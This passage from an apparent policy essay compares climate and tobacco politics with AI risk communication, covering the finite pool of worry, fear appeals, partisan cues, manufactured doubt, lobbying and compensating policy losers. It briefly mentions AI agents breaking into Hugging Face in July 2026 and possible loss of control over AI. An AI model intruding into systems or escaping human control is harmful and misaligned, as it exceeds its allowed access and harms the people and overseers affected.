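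A related idea is psychological distance. An event can seem distant because it lies far in the future, happens far away, affects other kinds of people or may never happen. People tend to think about distant events in abstract terms, so campaigners concluded that they should make climate change feel closer. In a 2024 experiment on 59,440 people in 63 countries, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues found that an exercise designed to do this strengthened belief in climate change more than any of the ten other interventions they tried, but only by 2.3 per cent. Even if climate change does seem distant to people, making it feel closer may do little to change their beliefs.

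Some AI harms are close on all these measures. A worker whose employer has just bought an AI system can easily imagine losing their job. Loss of control over AI seems distant mainly because it may never happen, so it has no obvious equivalent to a video of a local flood.

Weber also warned that raising concern about global warming could lower concern about other risks. Her warning rests on the "finite pool of worry", the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so concern about a new threat has to displace concern about an old one. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to the psychologist Patricia Linville and a colleague. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, Weber said that American concern about climate change dipped after the attacks of September 2001 and again in the financial crisis of 2008, because people had something more pressing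 to fear. These dips fit the theory but hardly prove it, because so many other things changed in those years.

Covid-19 was a better test because it frightened almost everyone at once and had nothing to do with the climate. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, participants considered climate change as serious as before. The fourth measure was its seriousness for themselves and their families, and the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. In June 2020, 55 per cent considered climate change a bigger threat to the world than Covid-19, while 33 per cent considered Covid-19 the bigger threat.

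People did tweet less about climate change during the pandemic. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent in its first six months. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* reports a similar decline in tweets about climate change and interprets it as support for the theory that people have a limited capacity for worry. But people can be too busy to tweet about something that still worries them. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured both worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As both rose for Covid-19, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not.

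Attention therefore seems to be more limited than worry. Evensen and colleagues caution that they asked more about seriousness than emotion, and that climate change may have become a lasting concern since the earlier studies. A newer concern, such as AI, might be easier to displace.

### Whether fear of extinction displaces other worries about AI

Many critics of the existential risk debate make a version of the finite-pool argument. They fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

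The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, participants also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

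The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risk differed from those of the control group.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people, US) | May 2024 (3,000 people, US and UK) | June 2024 (4,800 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
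| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.*

The frightening headlines slightly raised concern about existential risk, as expected, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm. The only result that supports the critics is a fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points would be surprising.

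Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They also rated the two as roughly equal in impact, which is strange when comparing biased software with human extinction. The scale stopped at 10, so people who gave both a high score had little room to separate them. Even so, the result fits Baum and colleagues' first lesson, that the severity of a global risk may not be enough to motivate action.

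The experiments only partly test the critics' claim, because participants read five headlines and answered at once, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. More importantly, participants didn't have to give up anything on one risk to attend to another. A person can worry about two risks at once, but a minister can't give the same hour or the same million pounds to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding counts against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open whether institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention are affected. The Covid-19 evidence suggests looking for distraction in institutions, because attention was what ran short. To find out, researchers would have to track parliamentary debates, newspaper space and research grants over time.

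Survey data also suggest that worries accumulate. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, analysed the answers of 5,255 American adults whom the Pew Research Center had surveyed in August 2024. They used a statistical method that sorts people by their pattern of answers, and found four groups:

- Concerned Pragmatists (43 per cent) were mostly "very concerned" about each of six harms from AI, such as impersonation, misuse of personal data and job loss.
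- The Extreme Alarm group (29 per cent) was mostly "extremely concerned" about all six.
- Moderate Skeptics (18 per cent) were "somewhat concerned".
- The AI Ambivalent (11 per cent) had no typical level of concern, and trusted AI the most.

The people most alarmed about AI also considered speeding, drunk driving and distracted driving the most serious problems in their communities. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people had a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. Rafe and colleagues attribute the pattern to worldviews that make some people sensitive to danger in general. Another possible explanation is that some people choose the strongest answer to any question, and the data can't easily rule this out. The group's name, "Extreme Alarm", can mislead because none of the six harms involved extinction.

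### Messages about agreement and danger

Climate campaigners have worked hard to tell people that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. The theory is that many people underestimate this agreement, and that correcting them will change their other beliefs. Sander van der Linden and colleagues called perceived consensus a "gateway belief" in 2015, after an experiment in which Americans who read about the consensus became slightly more convinced and more worried. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues reported that they had tested this message on more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. It corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement and slightly increased their worry and their belief that climate change is real and human-made, but it had no direct effect on their support for public action.

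The message depends on a consensus, which AI mostly lacks. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, a popular series of long interviews. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about present facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks guaranteeing control of a superintelligent system would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

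A large survey points the same way as the podcast's guests, who are not a representative sample of experts. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16 per cent. A campaigner could truthfully say that at least half of those who answered put the risk at 5 per cent or more. This is a consensus that the danger should be taken seriously, and it is weaker than the consensus on climate change.

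*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) shows how much a single event can change people's views, and how much the result depends on who attends. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave a 13-minute talk, answered counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 minutes, and then took audience questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the same survey before and after.

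Participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The rise in the median overstates the change, because participants chose between broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose by about six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 participants didn't change their answer. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

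The respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their starting estimate was ten times the median among AI researchers. The survey had no comparison group, respondents answered just after the event, and one of the two researchers was the speaker they had come to hear. The survey shows that such an event can change the views of interested newcomers for at least an hour, but not how the same talk would affect a random audience or whether the change would last until the next election.

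Neither the Harvard survey nor Hoes and Gilardi's experiments isolated the effect of a consensus message. Testing one would mean telling a random half of participants how many experts agree on a specific claim about AI and comparing the two halves. Hoes and Gilardi came close to testing a fear appeal, a message that tries to change behaviour by frightening people, but they measured beliefs rather than behaviour.

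Experiments mostly don't support the claim that fear backfires in general, although the climate practitioner in the first section blamed messages of doom for denial and helplessness. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on fear appeals, many of them about health, and found that the appeals moderately changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The appeals worked better when they also told people how to protect themselves, and better for one-time actions, such as getting a vaccination, than for actions people must repeat.

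In the 63-country experiment, alarming information about the climate increased people's willingness to share information by 12 per cent, more than any other intervention did. No intervention got people to do more of a tedious task that would get trees planted, and several made them do less. The practitioner may therefore have been right about alarm's effect on action but wrong about its effect on attention. Getting people to act is harder with AI, because a smoker can quit but a citizen who fears a rogue AI system has no equivalent remedy. A campaign would at least need to make a concrete political request, such as asking people to support a particular bill.

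### How climate change became a party issue

In the United States, worry about climate change came to depend heavily on party. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap later traced the change through Gallup polls. In 2001 Democrats were about ten percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that the effects of global warming had already begun, and by 2010 the gap was about 40 points. In *Public Understanding of Climate Change in the United States*, Weber and Stern (2011) asked why the public had become more divided while the science became firmer.

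The most common explanation is that people respond to elite cues, which are signals from party leaders or other trusted figures about what to think. Most voters have no time to study atmospheric physics, so they follow people who seem to share their values. Experiments show that these cues can strongly influence opinion. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported that liberal students would support a harsh welfare policy, and conservative students a generous one, if they believed their party had endorsed it. Most of them denied that the party's position had influenced them.

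Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the autumn of 1997, when President Clinton's administration campaigned for action on global warming ahead of the Kyoto conference. Average opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart. Robert Brulle and colleagues later combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that public concern followed politicians' statements and votes and the state of the economy much more closely than extreme weather or new science. Companies that funded doubt about the science gave politicians arguments to use, but voters mostly heard those arguments from people they already trusted.

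Cues from the other party can matter as much as cues from one's own. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage of climate change and found many more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones. Republican voters' scepticism tended to rise after the Democratic messages, which suggests that they were reacting against people they disliked. If this is right, prominent Democrats such as Al Gore may have helped to polarise the issue by campaigning on it, even though their claims about the science were broadly correct. However, the evidence is about timing, so some third factor could have driven both the coverage and the scepticism.

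The legal scholar Dan Kahan's theory of cultural cognition gives a deeper reason for following one's group. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but they can lose friends over it, so it makes sense for them to believe what the people around them believe. If Kahan is right, clever people should be better at this, because they can find better arguments for their group's view.

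In 2012 Kahan and colleagues tested whether ignorance explains why some people worry little about climate change. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the seriousness of the risk from 0 to 10, and measured their science literacy and skill with numbers. Contrary to that explanation, people who scored higher on science and numbers were slightly less worried on average. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among people who favoured equality and collective responsibility, but with less concern among people who favoured hierarchy and self-reliance. The gap between the two groups was widest among those who knew the most science.

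Critics don't dispute the pattern so much as Kahan's explanation for it:

- The study is a snapshot, so it doesn't show that learning science pushes anyone towards an extreme.
- Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have pointed out that people who start with different beliefs, and trust different sources, can reasonably judge the same evidence differently. They needn't be protecting an identity.
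- The test measured general knowledge of science. When Jing Shi and colleagues measured knowledge of what causes climate change, in six countries, people who knew more were more concerned, even after taking their values into account.
- The United States is unusual. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues compared 25 countries and found that conservatism had a much weaker link with climate scepticism in most of the others.

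The result most relevant to AI comes from a 2017 study by Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff, who looked for Kahan's pattern in a long-running national survey. They found that better-educated Americans were more divided along political or religious lines over stem cells, human evolution, the Big Bang and climate change. They found little sign of this for genetically modified food and nanotechnology. Education therefore seems to widen a division mainly where leaders or churches have already created one, and people can argue about a new technology for years without dividing by party.

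### What polls about AI measure

In the Pew data of August 2024, AI looked more like genetically modified food than like climate change, in that views of it differed little by party. Rafe and colleagues used party, ideology, age, sex, education, income, race and region to predict which of their four groups a person belonged to, but these factors explained very little of the variation. The odds of being in the Extreme Alarm group rather than the Concerned Pragmatists were 20 per cent higher for Republicans than for Democrats, though people who called themselves conservative were slightly less likely than liberals to be in that group. Education hardly mattered. When the researchers analysed Republicans and Democrats separately, they found nearly the same four patterns in each party.

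The partisan gap over AI has also moved in the opposite direction from the gap over climate change, narrowing as worry increased. In 2021, according to the Pew Research Center, 45 per cent of Republicans and 31 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 per cent.

Republicans and Democrats differ in how much they trust the United States to regulate AI. In a 2025 Pew survey, 44 per cent of Americans said they trusted their country to do so effectively and 47 per cent said they did not, but 54 per cent of Republicans expressed trust, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. A Republican had just become president, and people generally trust a government more when their own party runs it, so the answers probably reflect feelings about the administration as much as feelings about AI rules. If so, the gap should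 reverse after a Democrat wins the presidency. If it doesn't, the parties may be starting to disagree about regulation itself.

People who are worried about AI don't necessarily trust the government to deal with it. In Pew's August 2024 survey, about two-thirds of the Concerned Pragmatists and of the Extreme Alarm group said regulation had not gone far enough, while 62 per cent of all adults had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Someone can want stricter rules and still expect officials to write bad ones, so public worry may not mean support for a new agency.

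Americans had hardly more confidence in the industry, with 59 per cent in that survey saying they had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which people trusted AI more in their personal lives than in the hands of companies or governments. A customer can like a company and enjoy its chatbot but still doubt that it would hold back a dangerous model, so the company's ranking in a survey of corporate reputations may be a poor measure of public support for regulating it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) handles this well by using separate questions on eight possible harms, support for further development and whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

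The wording of a question and the choice of respondents matter just as much. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the danger of human extinction from AI as a priority, as it does pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares list what happened when pollsters put the same sentence to different people:

| Respondents | Year | Share who agreed |
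|---|---|---|
| 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |
| 1,001 US voters | 2023 | 70% |
| 89 people at the Harvard event, before it began | 2026 | 93% |

YouGov polled the voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger regulation. The result is probably accurate for the question asked, but voters could agree with the sentence without giving anything up, and it puts AI beside two dangers that almost everybody takes seriously. Hoes and Gilardi's participants, who rated several outcomes one by one, thought extinction less likely than job losses or misinformation. The two results are compatible, because people can want governments to guard against something they consider unlikely, just as most homeowners insure against fire. Campaigners and industry lobbyists would mislead by citing only the result that suits them, whether the 70 per cent or the low ratings of likelihood.

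All of the national polls described here came before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a widely reported accident or cues from the parties could change worry, trust and liking by different amounts. Two conditions let politicians divide voters over the climate. Voters had few fixed opinions, and the leaders of the two parties took visibly opposite positions and kept repeating them. The first condition still held for AI in 2024. If AI follows the climate pattern, the leaders will split first, and a gap in worry will open afterwards, widest among the voters who follow politics most closely. A gap that appeared while the leaders still agreed would count against this account. Merkley and Stecula's work suggests that AI safety campaigners could guard against such a split by recruiting well-known supporters from both parties before either party makes the cause its own.

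## How companies and others with something to lose shape policy

The cues that divide voters often begin with companies that expect a policy to cost them money. The tobacco industry developed the most influential way of resisting, which was to cast doubt on the evidence. In December 1953, soon after researchers showed that tar from cigarette smoke gave mice tumours, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met a public relations firm in New York. A few weeks later they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They disputed the evidence, promised to pay for research into smoking and health, and set up a committee to do it. A tobacco executive described the strategy in a 1969 memo, writing that "doubt is our product".

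Doubt is useful to a company because it can delay a new rule even if the company doesn't win the argument. Science always leaves some questions open, officials usually have to justify new rules, and reporters like to quote both sides. As long as the disagreement stays visible, the company can keep selling its product.

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces the tactic of casting doubt on scientific evidence from tobacco to acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Some of the same people were involved in more than one of these disputes. The physicist Frederick Seitz ran a research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds, then helped to found the George C. Marshall Institute, which spent years disputing climate science.

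### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Exxon's record shows how far a company's public doubts can differ from its own research. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared all 16 known temperature projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. The projections came from seven internal memos and five scientific papers. Depending on how the test was done, 63 to 83 per cent of them agreed with the measurements within the margin of error. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04, which was about what academic and government scientists expected.

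They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100 per cent, and one no more accurate than the no-warming forecast scores zero. The projections that Exxon's scientists modelled themselves averaged 72 per cent. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

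In public, Exxon's leaders said climate science was too uncertain to use. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, wrote in 2000 that nobody understood the climate well enough to make "reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, was still questioning the main causes of climate change in 2013. Supran adds in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023) that the company kept quiet about stranded assets, the oil fields and equipment that strict climate policy would make worthless.

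Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against Exxon and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in it. That is a reason to check the arithmetic, which anyone can do because the documents are public. A more serious limit is that an accurate forecast in a memo doesn't prove the chief executive believed it. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, so Exxon didn't keep all its science secret, though what it told newspaper readers differed from what it told other scientists.

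Companies also acted through groups with neutral names. Oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions. Its technical advisers wrote in 1995 that the science behind the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied", but the coalition continued to deny it. Direct lobbying cost far more. Robert Brulle counted over $2 billion spent on climate lobbying in Washington between 2000 and 2016.

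The effect of lobbying is hard to measure because companies lobby most when a bill is already in trouble or popular. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied the climate bill that passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but not the Senate. They used changes in companies' share prices as a betting market changed its odds on the bill to identify which companies expected to gain or lose from it. Combining this with lobbying records, they estimated that lobbying on both sides cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. Companies that expected to lose had more influence per dollar than those that expected to gain.

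### Arguments that accept the problem

As climate denial became harder to defend, opponents of climate policy began to admit the problem but still argue for waiting. Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*, identify 12 such arguments and sort them into four groups. They started with a list from their own experience and refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and news from four countries, so their list doesn't show how common or effective each argument is. Most of the arguments closely resemble ones made about AI policy.

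| Group | Example from climate policy | Relative in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Redirect responsibility** | Britain emits 1.8 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, so it shouldn't close its smelters | If American companies slow down, Chinese ones will get there first |
| **Offer partial solutions** | Electric planes are on the horizon | Future AI systems will solve the safety problem for us |
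| **Emphasise the downsides** | A tax on flights would hurt hard-working families | Every year of delay costs lives that AI medicine could save |
| **Surrender** | Society can't reorganise itself fast enough | Nobody can stop a technology whose time has come |

Industries can redirect responsibility to each other. Lamb and colleagues quote a board member of a car manufacturer who wants a carbon price only if farming pays it too, and an Irish farmers' group whose first suggestion for climate action is cleaner cars.

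They accept that such arguments often contain some truth and that people may make them in good faith. The truth in them matters even more for AI. If Britain stops emitting its 1.8 per cent, the planet warms slightly less whatever China does, but if a cautious developer stops and a careless one takes its place, the danger may stay the same or grow. The claim about medicine is also stronger than the claim about flights, because people would die if life-saving treatments were delayed by a year.

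Whether an argument is true doesn't show whether someone is using it to delay action. What they propose next reveals more. Someone who worries that China will race ahead could press for an agreement with China, or for ways to check what Chinese developers do. If they propose nothing, they are treating the worry as a reason not to act.

Advocates of action can also cause delay. In *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, a reply to Lamb and colleagues, Paul Stern (2020) criticises campaigners who insist on transforming society and reject smaller steps. An AI campaigner who opposes a testing law because they think only a complete halt would be enough is making the same mistake, unless the law would make a halt less likely.

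### Which of these methods AI companies use

By 2018, people who study risk could see that doubt about the dangers of advanced AI might be used for political ends. Large companies were developing the technology, regulation could threaten their profits, and many people were already sceptical of the risks. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company had played down the danger. But nobody was buying advertisements to spread doubt, and of 45 projects then trying to build artificial general intelligence, only two dismissed the risks.

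Much of the scepticism came from the history of AI research rather than from corporate money. AI researchers had promised too much in the 1960s, and funders cut their budgets in the 1970s and again around 1990. Many who lived through these cuts disliked talk of superhuman machines because they feared another collapse. Lobbyists could quote these doubts even though the researchers held them sincerely.

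Organised efforts to spread doubt could work better for AI than they did for tobacco. Doctors who studied lung cancer didn't work for cigarette companies, but many of the people who understand frontier models best are paid to build them. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* reports that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs were going into industry by the early 2020s, up from about a fifth two decades earlier. Some AI developers also own search engines and social networks, which no oil company did. And companies wouldn't have to invent a controversy, because experts already disagree about catastrophic risk.

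So far, though, there is much more evidence of lobbying and campaign spending on AI than of organised efforts to spread doubt. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in the United States in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent far more, $24 million in 2024, but most of that probably had little to do with AI safety.

Elections have attracted far more money. In August 2025 a political committee called Leading the Future announced that it had over $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one light national framework in place of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, as a New York legislator. Such spending can work even if the target wins, because other legislators see that sponsoring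 a safety bill may bring them well-funded opposition. Meta set up its own political committees that year.

Wealthy companies don't always get the policies they want. In 2025 several technology companies and investors backed a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The AI industry is also already divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The big tobacco companies, by contrast, stayed united for about forty years, until Liggett admitted in 1997 that smoking causes cancer.

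No AI counterpart to the Exxon memos, a large body of internal research that contradicted what the company told the public, has become public. This is weak evidence that AI companies are honest, because journalists published the Exxon documents in 2015, almost forty years after the first was written, and there has been much less time for similar documents from AI companies to come out.

### Executives who warn about their own products

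The largest difference between AI and older industries is that the heads of leading AI companies have publicly warned about the dangers of their own technology. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that listed AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a danger to humanity. In 1994, by contrast, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Observers explain this difference in various ways.

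One explanation for AI executives' warnings about the technology is that they are sincere. In early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He had no AI company to protect at the time. In an email to Elon Musk that year, he wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should get there first. The email wasn't written for the public and came out only through a later lawsuit. It shows that his private worry was consistent with his public one, and how easily such worry can become a reason to build AI.

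Another explanation is that warnings are good for business. Just Security argues that the largest companies call for regulation at least partly in the hope that it will entrench them and raise their competitors' costs. In the extreme form, which economists call regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American air fares and routes, admitted no new major airlines between 1938 and deregulation in 1978. Licensing frontier AI could protect today's developers in the same way.

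Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a related charge, that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work" and direct governments' energy to speculative future systems. But the rules it criticizes apply to the companies telling these stories, which have to test their largest models and hand over technical information. That is a reason to doubt that the stories are meant as a distraction, though a company might still prefer those duties to strict rules on copyright or privacy.

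Both motives can operate at once. The economist Bruce Yandle described coalitions of "bootleggers and Baptists". Laws against Sunday liquor sales pleased Baptists, who thought drinking wrong, and bootleggers, who sold more when the shops were shut. In AI, the same company may play both roles. The energy researcher writing in Resources holds that AI companies want government to reduce the risks both because it's right and because they can't otherwise deliver the returns their investors demand.

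Public statements can't separate these explanations, because a sincere executive and a cynical one would say the same things. Other evidence can:

- **Which rules a company supports.** A company that wants to keep rivals out should favour licences and high fixed costs. One that is worried should also accept rules that bind mainly itself. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, so small competitors had little to fear from it directly. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The governor vetoed it.
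- **What a company says in private.** In June 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of the AI Act while Altman was calling for regulation in public. Internal documents would be the best evidence, as they were for Exxon.
- **Whether the position survives a change of political climate.** Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023. In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind about the best policy, or the politics around him may have changed.
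- **What a company gives up.** Forgoing a profitable release is much stronger evidence than signing a letter.

On this evidence, pure cynicism seems a weak explanation for at least some executives, who were worried before they had a stake. But companies have repeatedly endorsed rules in general and then resisted particular ones, so pure sincerity seems a weak explanation for them. A legislator can assess a proposed rule without deciding who is sincere, by checking who would have to comply, who would judge compliance, and whether a newcomer could still enter the market.

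### Who pays at home

Companies' influence is part of a broader dispute about why climate policy stalls. The usual explanation is that countries free ride on each other's efforts. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that the evidence for this explanation is weak given how influential it is. They think distributive conflict, a political fight mostly within each country over who gains and who loses from a policy, explains the record at least as well.

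Those who would lose from a policy usually have an advantage in such a fight. Suppose a rule costs each of 50 companies $100 million a year and benefits each of 330 million people by $20. The public gains $6.6 billion and the companies lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while few people would lobby for $20. Mildenberger adds in his book *Carbon Captured* that polluting industries often have influence whichever side wins, because their owners are close to parties of the right and their unions to parties of the left.

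Several governments have acted on climate change before others committed or after others withdrew, which we wouldn't expect if fear of free riders decided climate policy. Finland, Sweden and Norway taxed carbon before the first climate treaty existed. After President Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the European Union ratified it anyway and built a carbon market. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014, after a change of government at home.

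Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that these are the wrong tests. Standard models of free riding don't imply that countries will copy each other or that nobody will act without a treaty. A country that receives a tenth of the benefit of its own cuts will still make any cut for which that tenth exceeds the cost, whatever its neighbours do. Free riding would show up as every country cutting too little, which is what we see. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, argue that positive evidence for free riding is still missing.

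Kennard and Schnakenberg seem to be right about the logic, but their reply makes the theory hard to test by watching what governments do, because it fits both action and inaction. Experiments on voters help a little. If people think like wary negotiators, a foreign promise to cut emissions on condition that others do the same ought to be persuasive. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) tested this in ten large emitting countries in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, and found that only unconditional pledges raised support for ambitious policy abroad. This is evidence against the idea that voters think like wary negotiators, but it also shows that they care what other countries do. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve had found in 2013 that people prefer climate agreements with more members.

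The two accounts can also be combined. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, starts with the costs of climate policy, which fall heavily on fossil fuel producers, who either lobby against it or pass the costs on to consumers. Enough governments then hold back that, from outside, they look like free riders.

Which account is right affects what AI reformers should do first. If the obstacle is free riding, an agreement between the United States and China should come first. If it is distributive conflict, such an agreement would face the same opponents in Washington as a domestic law, and reformers should start with those opponents. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the AI Act's binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. France had a promising developer, Mistral, which lobbied against the rules,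 and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Resistance from governments with a company to protect fits the distributive conflict account. But the governments also said they feared falling behind America and China, so the case doesn't rule out free riding.

Hafner-Burton and Mildenberger find in *Confronting Our Common Enemy* that pro-carbon interests can capture policy in autocracies as well as democracies, sometimes to a similar degree. In AI, China may be able to resist such capture when it chooses to. Between 2020 and 2023, its government broke up Alibaba and accepted losses of trillions of dollars in the value of its technology companies. Just Security doubts that Washington or Brussels would tolerate the same.

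### Creating winners and compensating losers

Where climate policy has lasted, governments have usually given someone a reason to defend it. In 2000 Germany guaranteed a fixed price for twenty years to anyone who fed renewable electricity into the grid. Farmers, homeowners and small cooperatives put up panels and turbines, and manufacturers hired workers. Later governments that wanted to cut the payments met opposition from all of these groups. A carbon tax introduced at the same time would have met immediate opposition and had few supporters.

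Governments can also compensate those who would lose from a policy. When Germany decided in 2020 to stop burning coal by 2038, it promised up to €40 billion to mining regions and over €4 billion to the owners of power plants. Spain agreed with mining unions in 2018 to close most of its coal mines in return for early retirement, retraining and investment in the area. Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino compared how coal towns and similar places voted in the next election, and found that the governing Socialists gained ground in the coal towns, where they might have been expected to lose votes.

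These examples support GCRI's conclusion, drawn from four global risks, that success often depends on the people who stand to lose. But giving people a stake in a policy does not reliably protect it. The United States passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022, and much of the resulting investment went to districts that elected Republicans. In 2025 Congress cut back many of the subsidies, and nearly every House Republican voted for the cuts, including members whose districts had new factories. Three years may be too short for a new industry to become powerful, and party loyalty can outweigh local jobs.

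Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale predict who will fight over climate policy by looking at the assets people hold. Owners of oil fields lose if the policy succeeds, while owners of beach houses lose if it fails. Each group fights harder as its assets come under threat. A critic writing in E-International Relations points out that the three, like Aklin and Mildenberger, reject the view that climate change is a collective action problem. For AI, the assets at risk from strict policy include chips, data centres and shares in developers, whose value depends on expected growth.

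### Data centres, dividends and displaced workers

The essay in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, applies this experience to AI. It begins with local opposition, which has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of data centre projects in the United States, according to one report. More than a dozen states have considered moratoria on building them. Communities that produce coal, oil and gas often support these industries despite the pollution because they bring well-paid jobs, royalties and money for schools. Some renewable developers have learned to offer local benefits too. A large solar project in Indiana overcame early resistance and now provides millions of dollars in taxes and rent, buys steel locally and lets animals graze beside its panels. Data centre developers could hire locally, turn down large tax breaks and ask residents what they want.

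For the country as a whole, the essay suggests a "token tax" (a tax on the units of text that AI models process) or changes to capital gains tax, with part of the revenue going into a permanent fund. Alaska, Norway and others have set up similar funds with oil revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for such a fund for AI.

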